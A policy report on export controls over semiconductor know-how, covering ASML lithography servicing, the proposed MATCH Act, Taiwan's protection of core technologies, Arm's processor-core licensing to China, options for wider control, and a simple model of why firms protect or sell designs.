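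They calculate that each machine could make at most 2.4 million wafer exposures a year if it never stopped, and that at this rate the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. Their figures can also be used to estimate how many machines Huawei would need to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies. If a wafer holds about a hundred dies and only 20 percent of them work, the lowest yield they mention for SMIC's more difficult 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers. At 120 exposures per wafer, this would require 9.6 million exposures a year, the theoretical capacity of four machines. If the machines ran half the time, Huawei would need eight.

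Chinese factories also need immersion machines for phone processors, memory and ordinary chips, so eight is only a small part of their total demand. But the calculation suggests that a ban on new machines would do little to limit Huawei's AI chip production for several years. Yields, memory and other equipment seem to limit it more. Fedasiuk and Torres's case for restricting servicing is stronger, because it concerns the machines that China already has. They say those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers.

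It is uncertain how quickly the machines would deteriorate without ASML's support. Their owners could take parts from idle machines, train their own engineers and buy components through intermediaries. SMIC has also begun testing an immersion machine made in China. But keeping a machine aligned well enough for multipatterning is harder than keeping it running, because each additional exposure adds to the error, so losing support might hurt advanced production first.

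### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make the American exemption conditional on allies adopting matching controls. The version introduced in Congress in April 2026 gave them 150 days to do so, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group. The bill also named five Chinese chip companies for restriction, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported.

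The House committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), extended the deadline to 240 days and let the Commerce Secretary add up to 60 more. During that time, American officials would ask the allies to restrict "chokepoint" equipment throughout China, meaning machines and components that China and other countries of concern don't make in large numbers at comparable quality. The bill's minimum list of such equipment omits the overlay condition in one of the existing American entries, so it appears to cover every immersion machine, however poor its alignment.

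If an ally didn't comply, BIS would have to extend American controls to that country's machines. It could do this by removing the current exemption, claiming jurisdiction over machines with any American content, or restricting the American components that go into them. BIS could lift these controls if the ally later adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

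ASML would also need a licence to service its machines at Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and to service chokepoint equipment at most other Chinese plants. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and advice on good maintenance practice. ASML's field engineers provide much of this under ordinary support contracts. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as TSMC's factory in Nanjing, would be exempt.

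The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In the following months, supporters worked to attach it to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the defence bill's text, released on 8 December, contains a softened version. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The defence bill was not yet law, though the House could vote on it as early as that week, and the committee's deadlines and definitions may not survive in the final text.

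ASML opposes the bill. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, hoped that American politicians would see after the November elections that it was a bad idea, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and still provides about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

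The Dutch government objects mainly that the US bill to curb ASML's sales would let Washington decide what Dutch companies may export. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The Netherlands still cooperates with Washington on chips. In June, while lobbying against the bill, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

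American supporters of the bill also have more than one motive. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that gaps in allied controls let foreign competitors make sales that American toolmakers can't. Fedasiuk and Torres present the matter as one of national security, but they too regard extending American jurisdiction to Dutch machines as a last resort and expect it to cause serious friction with the Netherlands.

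The Dutch objection about sovereignty has some merit, but it doesn't undermine the case for restricting maintenance. The Netherlands could restrict it under Dutch law and keep control of the decision. ASML is unlikely to stop maintenance voluntarily, because its customers pay for it.

### Taiwan's core technologies and espionage offences

Taiwan's National Security Act, which the legislature amended in 2022, protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies". These are technologies whose loss would seriously harm Taiwan's security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The government published its first list of 22 technologies in December 2023 and has added to it since. The list includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, the key gases, chemicals and equipment for them, and some advanced packaging methods.

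Process size determines what is protected. The list covers a TSMC recipe for 7-nanometre chips whether the finished chip runs an AI model or a phone. Coverage under the American entry 3E001 depends on the chip the recipe helps to make, so the status of many recipes is unclear.

Article 3 of the act prohibits obtaining a listed secret by theft, fraud, unauthorised copying or other improper means. People with legitimate access may not copy, use or disclose it beyond what the owner has allowed, or keep it after the owner has asked them to delete it. Using a secret that one knows someone else took is also an offence.

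A person who takes a secret on behalf of a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or an organisation they control faces 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). If the person is not acting for any of these but intends the secret to be used outside Taiwan, the prison term is 3 to 10 years and the maximum fine is NT$50 million. A court can impose a larger fine if the offender gained more than the maximum. It can also fine the offender's employer, unless the employer did all it could to prevent the crime. The 2026 court case over TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets concerned these provisions.

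All of these offences require that the owner did not consent, so the espionage provisions would not apply if TSMC sold its 7-nanometre recipes to SMIC under a contract. But a Taiwanese company needs the economics ministry's permission to invest in China or to enter into "technology cooperation" there, which includes licensing know-how. Taiwan also requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods and technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations covered by this requirement.

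### Where TSMC may use its newest process

Taiwan has long limited the technology that its chipmakers may take to China. A Taiwanese foundry's process in China has to be at least one generation behind its process at home. On that basis, Taiwan allowed TSMC in 2016 to make 16-nanometre chips at a factory in Nanjing. The factory also needs American permission because it uses American equipment. BIS ended the factory's standing authorisation at the end of 2025 and replaced it with a licence that TSMC has to renew each year.

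Taiwan's legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in April 2025 to strengthen the government's review of overseas investment. A company needs advance approval if its overseas investment exceeds a set amount, goes to certain countries, or involves certain industries or technologies. The government can refuse for reasons that include national security and economic development.

The statute does not specify how far a foreign factory has to lag behind. In 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai spoke of a one-generation gap, the "N-1" rule, but by the end of that year officials were describing a two-generation gap, or "N-2". How strict either rule is depends on what officials count as a generation. TSMC has scheduled a 1.6-nanometre process between its 2-nanometre and 1.4-nanometre ones, and whether it counts as a full generation could determine what a factory in Arizona is allowed to make.

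This rule restricts transfers to allies as well as to China. Taiwan wants its most advanced factories at home because they provide jobs and tax revenue and give other countries a reason to care about the island's defence. The United States wants more of that production in Arizona. TSMC may therefore need Taiwanese approval to use a new process in Arizona, and then American authorisation to email the Arizona version of the recipe back to Taiwan.

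The maximum fine under the 2025 amendment is NT$10 million, or about US$300,000, which is small for a company investing tens of billions of dollars abroad. The government probably has more influence over TSMC through its control of land, water, electricity and permits in Taiwan, and through its shareholding of about 6 percent.

### Three ways of controlling the same knowledge

The table compares the three systems in four situations. It assumes that the secret is on the relevant country's list.

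| Situation | United States | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm sells the technology to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence | Permission for technology cooperation, and usually an export permit |
| A firm shows it to a Chinese employee at home | Licence in some cases | No licence | No export licence |
| A firm uses it in its own factory in an allied country | Licence or exception for some technology | Licence outside the EU | Investment approval; the newest processes stay in Taiwan |
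| An employee takes it for a Chinese company | Prison under export or espionage law | Prison under an espionage law widened in 2025, if it applies | 5 to 12 years in prison |

The Dutch approach suits ASML because its machines are large, few and dependent on support. Officials can tell where each one went, and a customer who gets one without permission still needs parts and engineers. TSMC's recipes can be copied in minutes and need no further deliveries from Taiwan, although the recipient has to adapt them to its own equipment. Under a licence requirement, Taiwanese officials would learn about the transfers that TSMC proposed, but the threat of prison is more likely to deter an engineer considering a competitor's offer.

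Taiwan's criminal law works best before an engineer leaves Taiwan, since prosecutors have little prospect of arresting anyone in China. Dutch rules give the government continuing power over machines in Chinese factories, but so far it has been reluctant to use that power to restrict ordinary maintenance.

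## Licensed processor designs and options for wider control

ASML sells machines and TSMC sells manufacturing, and both keep the underlying designs to themselves as far as they can. Some other companies sell designs. Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs to firms that build them into their own chips, and it sold no finished data-centre processor until 2026. Because Arm makes its money by voluntarily transferring design IP, its dealings with China show how export controls affect a firm that wants to share its technology.

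### What a core licence hands over

Most of the cores Arm licenses are for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and ordinary programs. AI data centres also need CPUs, because one CPU often coordinates several AI chips.

A customer who licenses a core gets a package of files and a contract. A "soft" core consists mainly of hardware-description code. The supplier also provides test programs, scripts for the EDA tools and manuals, and its engineers answer questions. A "hard" core is a finished layout for one manufacturing process. The supplier can send that layout straight to the foundry, which inserts it into the customer's chip, so the customer sees little more than an outline and the positions of the connections.

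A soft core reveals far more than a finished chip. Someone who buys a chip can run programs on it, but to recover its circuits they would have to strip it layer by layer and image it with an electron microscope. According to the eCFR, BIS imposes a worldwide licence requirement on software that rebuilds a layout from such images (ECCN 3D907). Even a perfect reconstruction would lack the original code and its comments.

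An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, with the binary code for each. A core is a circuit that carries out those commands. Its speed depends on design choices that the instruction set doesn't specify, such as how many commands the core starts at once. A program compiled for Arm's instruction set runs on any core that implements it. Apple and Huawei have both designed their own cores for Arm's instruction set.

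A licence for the instruction set alone transfers much less know-how because Arm publishes the manuals, so the customer is mostly paying for permission to use them. This limits what the EAR can do, since the regulations control the release of information and that permission doesn't release any.

### The test in ECCN 3E002

ECCN 3E002 covers technology for developing or producing a processor core, if 3E001 doesn't already cover it. The core's arithmetic unit must handle at least 32 bits at a time, as almost every modern core does outside the simplest controllers. The core must also meet at least one of these conditions:

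- It has a vector unit that performs more than two calculations at once on arrays of floating-point numbers of 32 bits or more, with registers that hold at least 32 numbers each.
- It can produce more than four floating-point results of 64 bits or more per clock cycle.
- It can produce more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle.

Floating-point numbers, which suit scientific work, have a movable decimal point, while fixed-point numbers, which are common in signal processing, keep it in one place. The entry does not cover technology for multimedia extensions, or for cores that are made on processes of 130 nanometres or coarser and have five or fewer metal layers.

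BIS controls 3E002 for national security reasons, so exports to nearly every country need authorisation. If the recipient gives written assurances, a licence exception covers many friendly destinations, but not China. The control also applies to deemed exports, so Arm may need a licence to show a Chinese engineer on a work visa in Texas the code for a fast CPU core, even though Nvidia can usually show the same engineer the layout of an H100 without one.

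The 64-bit condition seems to explain which of Arm's data-centre cores can go to China. The Neoverse V2, Arm's fastest design in 2022, has four vector pipelines, each 128 bits wide. Each pipeline holds two 64-bit numbers, so the core produces eight results per cycle, twice the limit. The slower Neoverse N2 has two such pipelines and produces four, which is exactly the limit and therefore allowed. (This counts a combined multiplication and addition as one result.)

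### Arm and Alibaba

On 14 December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had decided it could not license its Neoverse V cores to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Arm had concluded that neither the United States nor Britain would approve an export licence because the cores' performance was too high, according to a Reuters summary carried by Rappler. This was the first known time Arm had decided it could not export its most advanced designs to China. The restrictions came from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, which both countries apply, not from the American chip rules of two months earlier.

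Arm expected officials to refuse the sale of its V cores to Chinese customers, so it withheld them without waiting for a decision. It offered the cores to customers elsewhere, and the Financial Times's sources attributed the decision to export controls rather than fear of a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* noted that Arm designed the V1 and V2 for high-performance computing, including supercomputers, which also worry export officials.

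When Arm was preparing to sell shares in August 2023, it told investors that it was "unlikely" to get a licence for its best cores. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that Arm had also released a modified version of its interconnect, the circuitry that links cores to each other and to memory, to stay below the American limits for China. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, Arm said that its V series cores still needed American and British licences. It said it had met Chinese demand with other cores below the thresholds, and that the restriction had not materially harmed its business.

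The control therefore cost Arm little, though that may also mean that Chinese customers got most of what they needed. China's share of Arm's revenue fell from 25 percent to 19 percent in two years, but revenue from China grew by 7 percent in the second year. Because Arm profits from Chinese sales, it has some interest in reassuring investors, but it also has a legal duty not to mislead them.

Arm reaches most Chinese customers through Arm China, which has exclusive rights to sublicense some Arm designs in China. Arm has an indirect stake of about 4.8 percent in the company and no direct management rights, while Chinese investors hold just over half. Once a design has gone to Arm China, Arm depends on its contract and Arm China's compliance staff to control where it goes next, so export controls are most effective before the first transfer.

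In 2026 Arm began selling a finished processor, the AGI CPU, which contains 136 Neoverse V3 cores. Arm can't license the V3 core to a Chinese designer, but Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* reports that it can sell the chip to Chinese customers, because they don't receive the design and the chip complies with the limits for finished processors. The control on core designs, 3E002, is based on results per cycle in one core, while the control on finished chips, 3A090, is based on the whole chip's operations at low precision. Arm has not published the figures, but if each core has four 128-bit pipelines with instructions for multiplying 8-bit matrices, the chip would perform about 129 trillion operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) would then be about 1,030, well below the lowest limit of 1,600.

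It is reasonable to treat the chip more leniently than the core design, as with Nvidia's chips and layouts. But a buyer who wants computing power for a supercomputer may find the chip just as useful. One system that Arm developed with Supermicro holds 336 of these chips, with more than 45,000 cores in total.

Alibaba has kept designing chips. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reports that its chip unit, T-Head, expected to begin producing a second-generation chip in the second half of 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026) reports that T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong share listing in September. These developments provide little evidence about the effect of losing the V cores, because T-Head has recently worked mostly on AI accelerators, which don't depend on them.

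### An instruction set that nobody owns

Alibaba also had an alternative to Arm in RISC-V, an instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010. Anyone may download the specification and design a core for it without paying or asking permission. RISC-V International, the association that maintains it, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. Alibaba and Huawei are members.

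Export law can do almost nothing to restrict the RISC-V specification, because the Export Administration Regulations exclude published technology and the specification is on public websites. The Bureau of Industry and Security could write an exception to that exclusion, as it did for files used to make firearms, but copies are already widespread and Chinese engineers know the specification well enough to extend it themselves. If the bureau did so, American companies would lose much of their influence over a standard that the rest of the world kept using.

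The design of a RISC-V core can still be secret. The American company SiFive licenses RISC-V cores, and 3E002 applies to them as it does to Arm's. But Chinese groups publish good cores of their own. Alibaba released the code of one in 2021, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes a faster family called XiangShan. In 2025 Alibaba's research arm introduced a RISC-V core for servers. Alibaba was designing RISC-V cores before 2022, so Arm's refusal can't have prompted the work, though it made it more valuable.

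In October 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, called for Americans to be required to get a licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. This proposal was better targeted than controlling the specification, because it would have covered the unpublished advice that engineers give each other. But it would also have covered much harmless standards work, and BIS didn't include it in its chip rules of 2023 and 2024.

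### New list entries for accelerator cores

An accelerator core is a block that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in AI models. Phone chips contain small cores, and data-centre chips contain many cores or large ones. Some companies license accelerator cores the way Arm licenses CPU cores. Export control entry 3E002 is poorly suited to controlling them.

A core that performs 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations on 8-bit integers per cycle is outside 3E002, however fast it is, if it lacks a large vector unit. It produces no 64-bit results, and the fixed-point condition excludes integer-only formats. At a billion cycles per second, one copy has a TPP of about 66, so a chip with 74 copies exceeds the 3A090.a limit of 4,800. BIS might argue that the core is technology "required" for that chip and so falls under 3E001, but the supplier could answer that it sells the same core for phones.

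BIS could close this gap with an entry that sets a limit for the core itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it add items to the control list, and it has listed pure information before. In January 2025 it created an entry for AI model weights, which it has since removed.

Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published Khan's study, have come closest to making a formal proposal. They recommend that BIS review its controls on licences for CPU cores and instruction sets, and consider expanding them. They examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that a few CPUs already exceeded the limits in 3A090 because designers had added units for AI calculations. They argued that a control on the finished CPU is weaker if the customer can license the parts. Both also advise a law firm on semiconductor policy.

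Wider controls on licensed processor designs would achieve less for accelerators than for CPUs. Feldgoise and Dohmen point out that CPU designers depend almost entirely on licensed IP, while most AI chips have custom instruction sets. Huawei designs its own accelerator cores, so the controls would mainly affect smaller companies. Suppliers would lose some Chinese sales and have to reclassify every product.

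The chief objection is that a limit on a core is easy to design around. Intel once disabled a vector extension in a CPU, first in software and then physically, and Feldgoise and Dohmen expect American designers to do the same to keep selling CPUs in China. Limits on accelerator cores are even easier to get around, because a customer can make up for cores of half the speed by using twice as many. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in June 2026 that a ban on exporting CPUs for AI would be nearly impossible because regulators could not set workable thresholds (The Standard, *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*). Haas has a commercial interest in the question because Arm sells such CPUs, but setting a workable threshold would still be difficult.

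### Letters and licence conditions

BIS could act faster by sending a supplier an "is informed" letter, as it did with the EDA vendors in May 2025. BIS would not need to set a threshold and could name a core, a customer or a whole country. The letter would stop a particular sale before the contract was signed, whereas a published rule might come too late.

In June 2026 BIS's parent department used the same power on information that had no physical form. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 12 June the department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. This suggests that BIS could halt a design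 licence within a day. But the supplier couldn't switch off code that a customer had already copied, whereas Anthropic could switch off the computers running its models.

A letter takes the government very little effort, but the supplier may lose an entire market overnight while its competitors go on selling. The usual complaint, which Woodward and Rogoyski also make about the June order, is that the government publishes no criteria, so firms and allies cannot plan.

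Conditions on export licences are a milder option. BIS can already attach them to any licence it grants, and an exporter who ignores them breaks the law. For a processor core, BIS could require the supplier to deliver a hard core directly to the foundry instead of readable code to the customer. It could also forbid sublicensing or cap the number of chips made. Such conditions would govern what the customer does with the design after a lawful transfer, which a simple approval or refusal can't do.

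Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar for hardware in Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. An exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a firm in a partly restricted country buy about 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting that to 200 in less trusted countries, unless the chips had security features such as a way to check their location. BIS has abandoned the rule, but the principle of giving buyers more access to products with better security would also apply to designs.

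This approach would not work in China because a state could probably defeat the protections, and Burga doesn't suggest using it there. Enforcing conditions also requires inspectors, and Burga describes BIS as chronically short of money and staff. A file can't report its location as a chip can, so checking a condition on a design would mean auditing the customer's computers.

Washington has also attached conditions to subsidies. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a company that takes a manufacturing grant must repay the grant if it knowingly licenses sensitive technology to a Chinese-controlled company or does joint research with one. TSMC, whose Arizona grant is worth up to $6.6 billion, has accepted those terms. The terms don't bind a company that took no grant, such as Nvidia.

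### Joint ventures and outbound investment

Licensing rules apply to one file or product at a time, but a joint venture can also transfer training, staff and working practices. AMD's 2016 joint venture in China transferred processor designs as well. In 2017 Senator John Cornyn introduced a bill that would have let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States review deals in which an American company contributed critical technology and support to a foreign partner. IBM and other companies objected that this duplicated export controls. Congress dropped the provision from the final legislation, which included the Export Control Reform Act.

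A Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, and Congress gave the programme its own statute in December 2025. The rule prohibits investment in firms that develop EDA software or design chips above the 3A090.a limits. It covers joint ventures but not ordinary licences to use a design. Arm told investors that the rule had not yet affected the company.

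Reviving Cornyn's provision would close the gap between the two systems by letting the government review and refuse a whole relationship, including the parts that need no export licence. But companies would face months of review for deals that are mostly harmless. IBM's objection is strong for technology already on the control list, but weaker for the unlisted know-how needed to use a listed file.

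### Security standards

A government could also require companies to protect their designs to a set standard, with rules on who may open files, how to encrypt them and how to screen employees. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) took a similar approach to model weights. It let companies from partner countries receive controlled weights outside those countries without a licence, but only if they stored the weights in facilities that met specified security guidelines.

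BIS could write a similar condition into any licence exception for chip technology. It has no obvious power to tell Nvidia how to store a file that never leaves the United States and that no foreign national opens, so a general storage requirement would probably need a new law. Defence contractors already accept such rules as a condition of government work.

Of these measures, security standards address theft most directly, but they would do nothing to stop a sale. Small IP suppliers would bear most of the expense, since Nvidia and TSMC presumably have strong protection already. Written standards also become outdated quickly, and a company may pass an inspection and still miss an intruder.

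### Designation and secrecy orders

Taiwan's list of core technologies gives trade secrets special protection against theft, while separate rules cover sales. South Korea's industrial technology law covers both. It designates "national core technologies", including advanced chip designs and processes, and requires their holders to protect them. Holders that developed a technology with state research money need approval to export it. Other holders must notify the government, which can intervene.

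The United States has no equivalent, so designation would require an act of Congress. Designation could cover a TSMC recipe in Arizona or an Nvidia layout even if no one planned to export it. Designated firms might find it harder to hire foreign engineers, attract investors or work with partners abroad. They would probably object most to the government gaining a permanent veto over assets it neither paid for nor owns.

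A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a skilled engineer to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office can withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order forbidding the applicant to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Disclosing the invention is a crime, and the owner can claim compensation.

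A secrecy order would stop a new circuit from becoming published information, which the EAR can't control. It would cover few of the secrets that matter here, because companies don't file patents on recipes or layouts they want to hide. Wider use might also lead inventors to avoid the patent office or delay filing. In 2012, at a congressional subcommittee's request, the office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions, but no extension followed.

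### The options compared

"Legally available" in the table means that the US government could act under existing law.

| Option | Theft or voluntary transfer? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| List entries for accelerator cores | Voluntary transfer | Legally available; Feldgoise and Dohmen proposed a review of controls on CPU cores and instruction-set licences |
| Letters to single firms | Voluntary transfer | Legally available; BIS has used them for EDA software |
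| Conditions on licences | Voluntary transfer; also theft from the customer, if they include security rules | Legally available for designs; Burga proposed a version for chips |
| Screening of joint ventures and investment | Voluntary transfer | Investment rules in force; Cornyn proposed review of technology contributed to joint ventures |
| Mandatory security standards | Theft | Legally available for licence exceptions; a general duty would probably need a new law |
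| Designation as protected national technology | Both | In force in South Korea; needs a new law in the United States |
| Secrecy orders on patents | Voluntary transfer, including publication | Legally available for national security; the patent office consulted on a wider version in 2012 |

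## The argument that firms would protect their secrets without being forced

Several options for wider control would place new duties on companies that already have strong commercial reasons to keep their designs secret, so critics doubt that the duties would achieve much. The version of their argument below combines industry comments, think-tank papers and an American debate about technology exports that began in the 1970s, and it is blunter than any single source.

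### The argument in steps

1. A chip company's value rests on knowledge that others lack. Nvidia has no factory of its own, so a competitor with its designs and software could order much the same chips from the same foundry.
2. A leak therefore creates a competitor, and the company can't get the secret back.
3. The company already has reason to pay for access controls, staff screening and lawyers, and it knows better than any official which files matter most.
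4. Trade-secret, patent and layout-design law already let it act against anyone who takes or copies its work.
5. A legal duty to protect the same secrets adds paperwork and expense but little protection.

Some official studies support parts of this argument. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) contrasted universities, which had never set up broad controls on access to sensitive information, with other research institutions, which had. BIS accepted that companies have an incentive to protect their secrets in 2024, when it let them keep their existing foreign staff on GAAFET work.

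Today's critics tend not to make the full argument. In a debate published as CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, the side opposed to export controls wanted to keep trading with China "while preserving domestic IP protection", and called the controls "a self-inflicted wound". The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) asked the Commerce Department for narrowly tailored controls because sales pay for research. Neither position depends on the claim that a company would never sell its knowledge, and the industry's history gives good reason to avoid that claim.

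### A verdict from 1976

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, considered the argument in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), when the main worry was the Soviet Union. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force that produced the report. Its subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state subcommittee.

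According to the task force, people sometimes argued that companies' "natural reluctance" to share know-how with competitors would deter them from sharing it abroad. It found this deterrent ineffective in three of the four industries, including chips. In each of those three, some companies had sold know-how that others in the industry considered proprietary. The sellers seemed to want exclusive access to state-controlled markets, or large cash payments to meet their need for capital.

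The exception was the American jet engine industry, which had very few suppliers, long development cycles and high capital costs. But the task force cautioned that a recent incident had shown the international jet engine industry responding to Communist buyers as other industries did. It didn't name the incident, which was probably Rolls-Royce's agreement in December 1975 to license its Spey engine to China.

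Parts of today's chip industry resemble the jet engine industry of 1976 more than the chip industry of 1976. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography and TSMC has very few at the leading edge, so by this reasoning both should be fairly reluctant to sell their newest know-how. Processor design has more competitors, and some of them have much less to lose than Nvidia from selling theirs.

The main report lists no individual sales, so its conclusion rests largely on the task force members' experience. Many came from large companies that might have gained if the government had stopped weaker competitors from selling know-how. They also recommended lighter controls on most products, which would have suited their employers. But they were in a good position to know what their industries were doing, and they described it unfavorably.

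The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures came near the top in all four industries, while trade exhibits and sales of products without detailed manuals came near the bottom. Recipients acquire know-how best when they can ask questions, try the answers and ask again, often for several years. The ranking doesn't include theft, but a thief gets the documents without the teaching. Companies therefore guard most against theft, which is often less useful to the recipient than a transfer the company might agree to.

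*Technology exports can hurt us*, a *Foreign Policy* article from the same period, disputed the view that American firms had protected the national economic interest by limiting technology exports. It drew on a study of 25 corporations that had been willing to release proprietary technology. Their motives ranged from needing capital to wanting to sell technology they no longer needed, and buyers had gained bargaining power. Since the study included only companies that were willing to sell, it can't show how common such companies were.

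### What private law can do

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret. An owner can sue someone who takes it, and a court can award damages or forbid its use. American law protects the information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, which gives companies another reason to spend on security.

A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from filing, but patents are public, so they do little to protect a process recipe that a company wants to keep secret. Layout-design rights cover the arrangement of circuits on a chip. The US version, created in 1984, lasts ten years and lets competitors study a protected layout and use what they learn in an original one.

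China has recently strengthened its own protection for chip designs. Revised regulations that took effect on 15 October 2026 let courts award punitive damages for serious infringement, according to AsiaOne's *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* (2026). Damages can be based on either the owner's losses or the infringer's gains. Applicants must declare that a layout is original and identify its original elements, and the authorities can reject applications that clearly don't meet these requirements.

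The new rules could help a foreign company whose layout a Chinese competitor copies closely. They would help less against someone who learned how the chip works and drew a new layout for another factory, as a thief would usually have to do. A drawback of registration is that the applicant has to give the authorities material about the design. For an AI chip above the American limits, sending unpublished material might require an export licence.

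The owner of these rights can waive them. If Nvidia licensed a design to a Chinese company, trade-secret and layout law would allow Nvidia to sue if the customer broke the terms, but would give the American government no way to object to the deal itself. China's government doesn't seem to regard private rights as enough either. AsiaOne cites a Financial Times report that Chinese policymakers were considering measures to stop strategically important technology from going abroad, possibly including limits on the overseas production of advanced chips based on Chinese designs.

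### How much security a firm would buy

A small model shows how far self-interest goes against theft. It is an illustration with invented numbers, all in millions of dollars. A firm spends *s* on security, and *p(s)* is the chance that a thief succeeds anyway. A theft costs the firm *L* in lost business. It also costs everyone else *E*, which includes any military harm. The firm ignores *E* and chooses *s* to minimise:

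s + p(s)L

Society as a whole would want to minimise:

s + p(s)(L + E)

Suppose that p(s) = 0.5e^(−0.05s), L = 1,000 and E = 9,000. With no security the chance of theft is 50 percent, and every additional 14 million or so halves it. The firm keeps spending until one more million saves it only a million in expected losses:

0.025 × L × e^(−0.05s) = 1, so s = 20 × ln(0.025L)

With L at 1,000, the firm spends about 64. Replacing L with L + E, which is 10,000, gives society's choice of about 110.

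| Choice | Spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss to everyone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security | 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| What the firm chooses | 64 | 2% | 200 | 264 |
| What society would choose | 110 | 0.2% | 20 | 130 |

Going from no security to the level society would choose would save about 4,870. The firm accepts ten times as much risk as society would, but it still achieves 97 percent of that saving voluntarily. Forcing it to spend the additional 46 would save about another 134. If the rule also brought paperwork, inspections and slower hiring that cost more than 134, it would do more harm than good. On these numbers, the critics are nearly right about theft from a large company.

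The argument is much weaker for small firms. Suppose a supplier holds part of the same secret but would lose only 100 if somebody stole it, while the harm to others is still 9,000. The supplier spends about 18 on security and accepts a 20 percent risk of theft. The total expected cost to the supplier and others is then about 1,840, compared with about 130 at the level of spending that is best for society. A supplier with less than 40 to lose would spend nothing. A small supplier's customers can write security terms into their contracts, and large chip companies do, but the supplier may be unable to pay for the damage if it breaks those terms.

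Nobody has measured *E* for a real chip design, and a foreign intelligence service may be harder to keep out than the formula implies. If security spending is less effective than in the model, the remaining risk is higher, but a legal duty would not necessarily reduce it cheaply.

### Why a firm would sell

In a theft the firm receives nothing, but in a sale it receives a price, *P*. It makes sense for the firm to sell whenever:

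P > L

If a buyer offers 1,200 for the secret in the example, the firm gains 200 by selling, and other people lose 9,000. The firm would still sell if they lost 90,000, because its calculation doesn't include *E*.

A high *E* may even make a sale more likely, because a state-backed buyer that wants a processor for military work may offer more than the design is worth commercially. The owner can also reduce its own loss by selling an older generation or by limiting the buyer to one country.

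*L* also differs between firms that hold similar knowledge. A market leader may lose a great deal if a new competitor appears, while a company with few sales in that market has little to lose and may need the money. The buyer needs only one willing seller. A firm that suspects another will sell first has less reason to hold out, because the new competitor will appear anyway.

An export licence gives the decision to someone who is supposed to consider *E*. The government could instead rely on fines, but only if they are large or likely enough to outweigh the profit. Cadence's penalties were roughly three times the value of its sales to the Chinese military university. A vendor that cared only about money and counted all of that revenue as profit would have refused the sales only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least about one in three.

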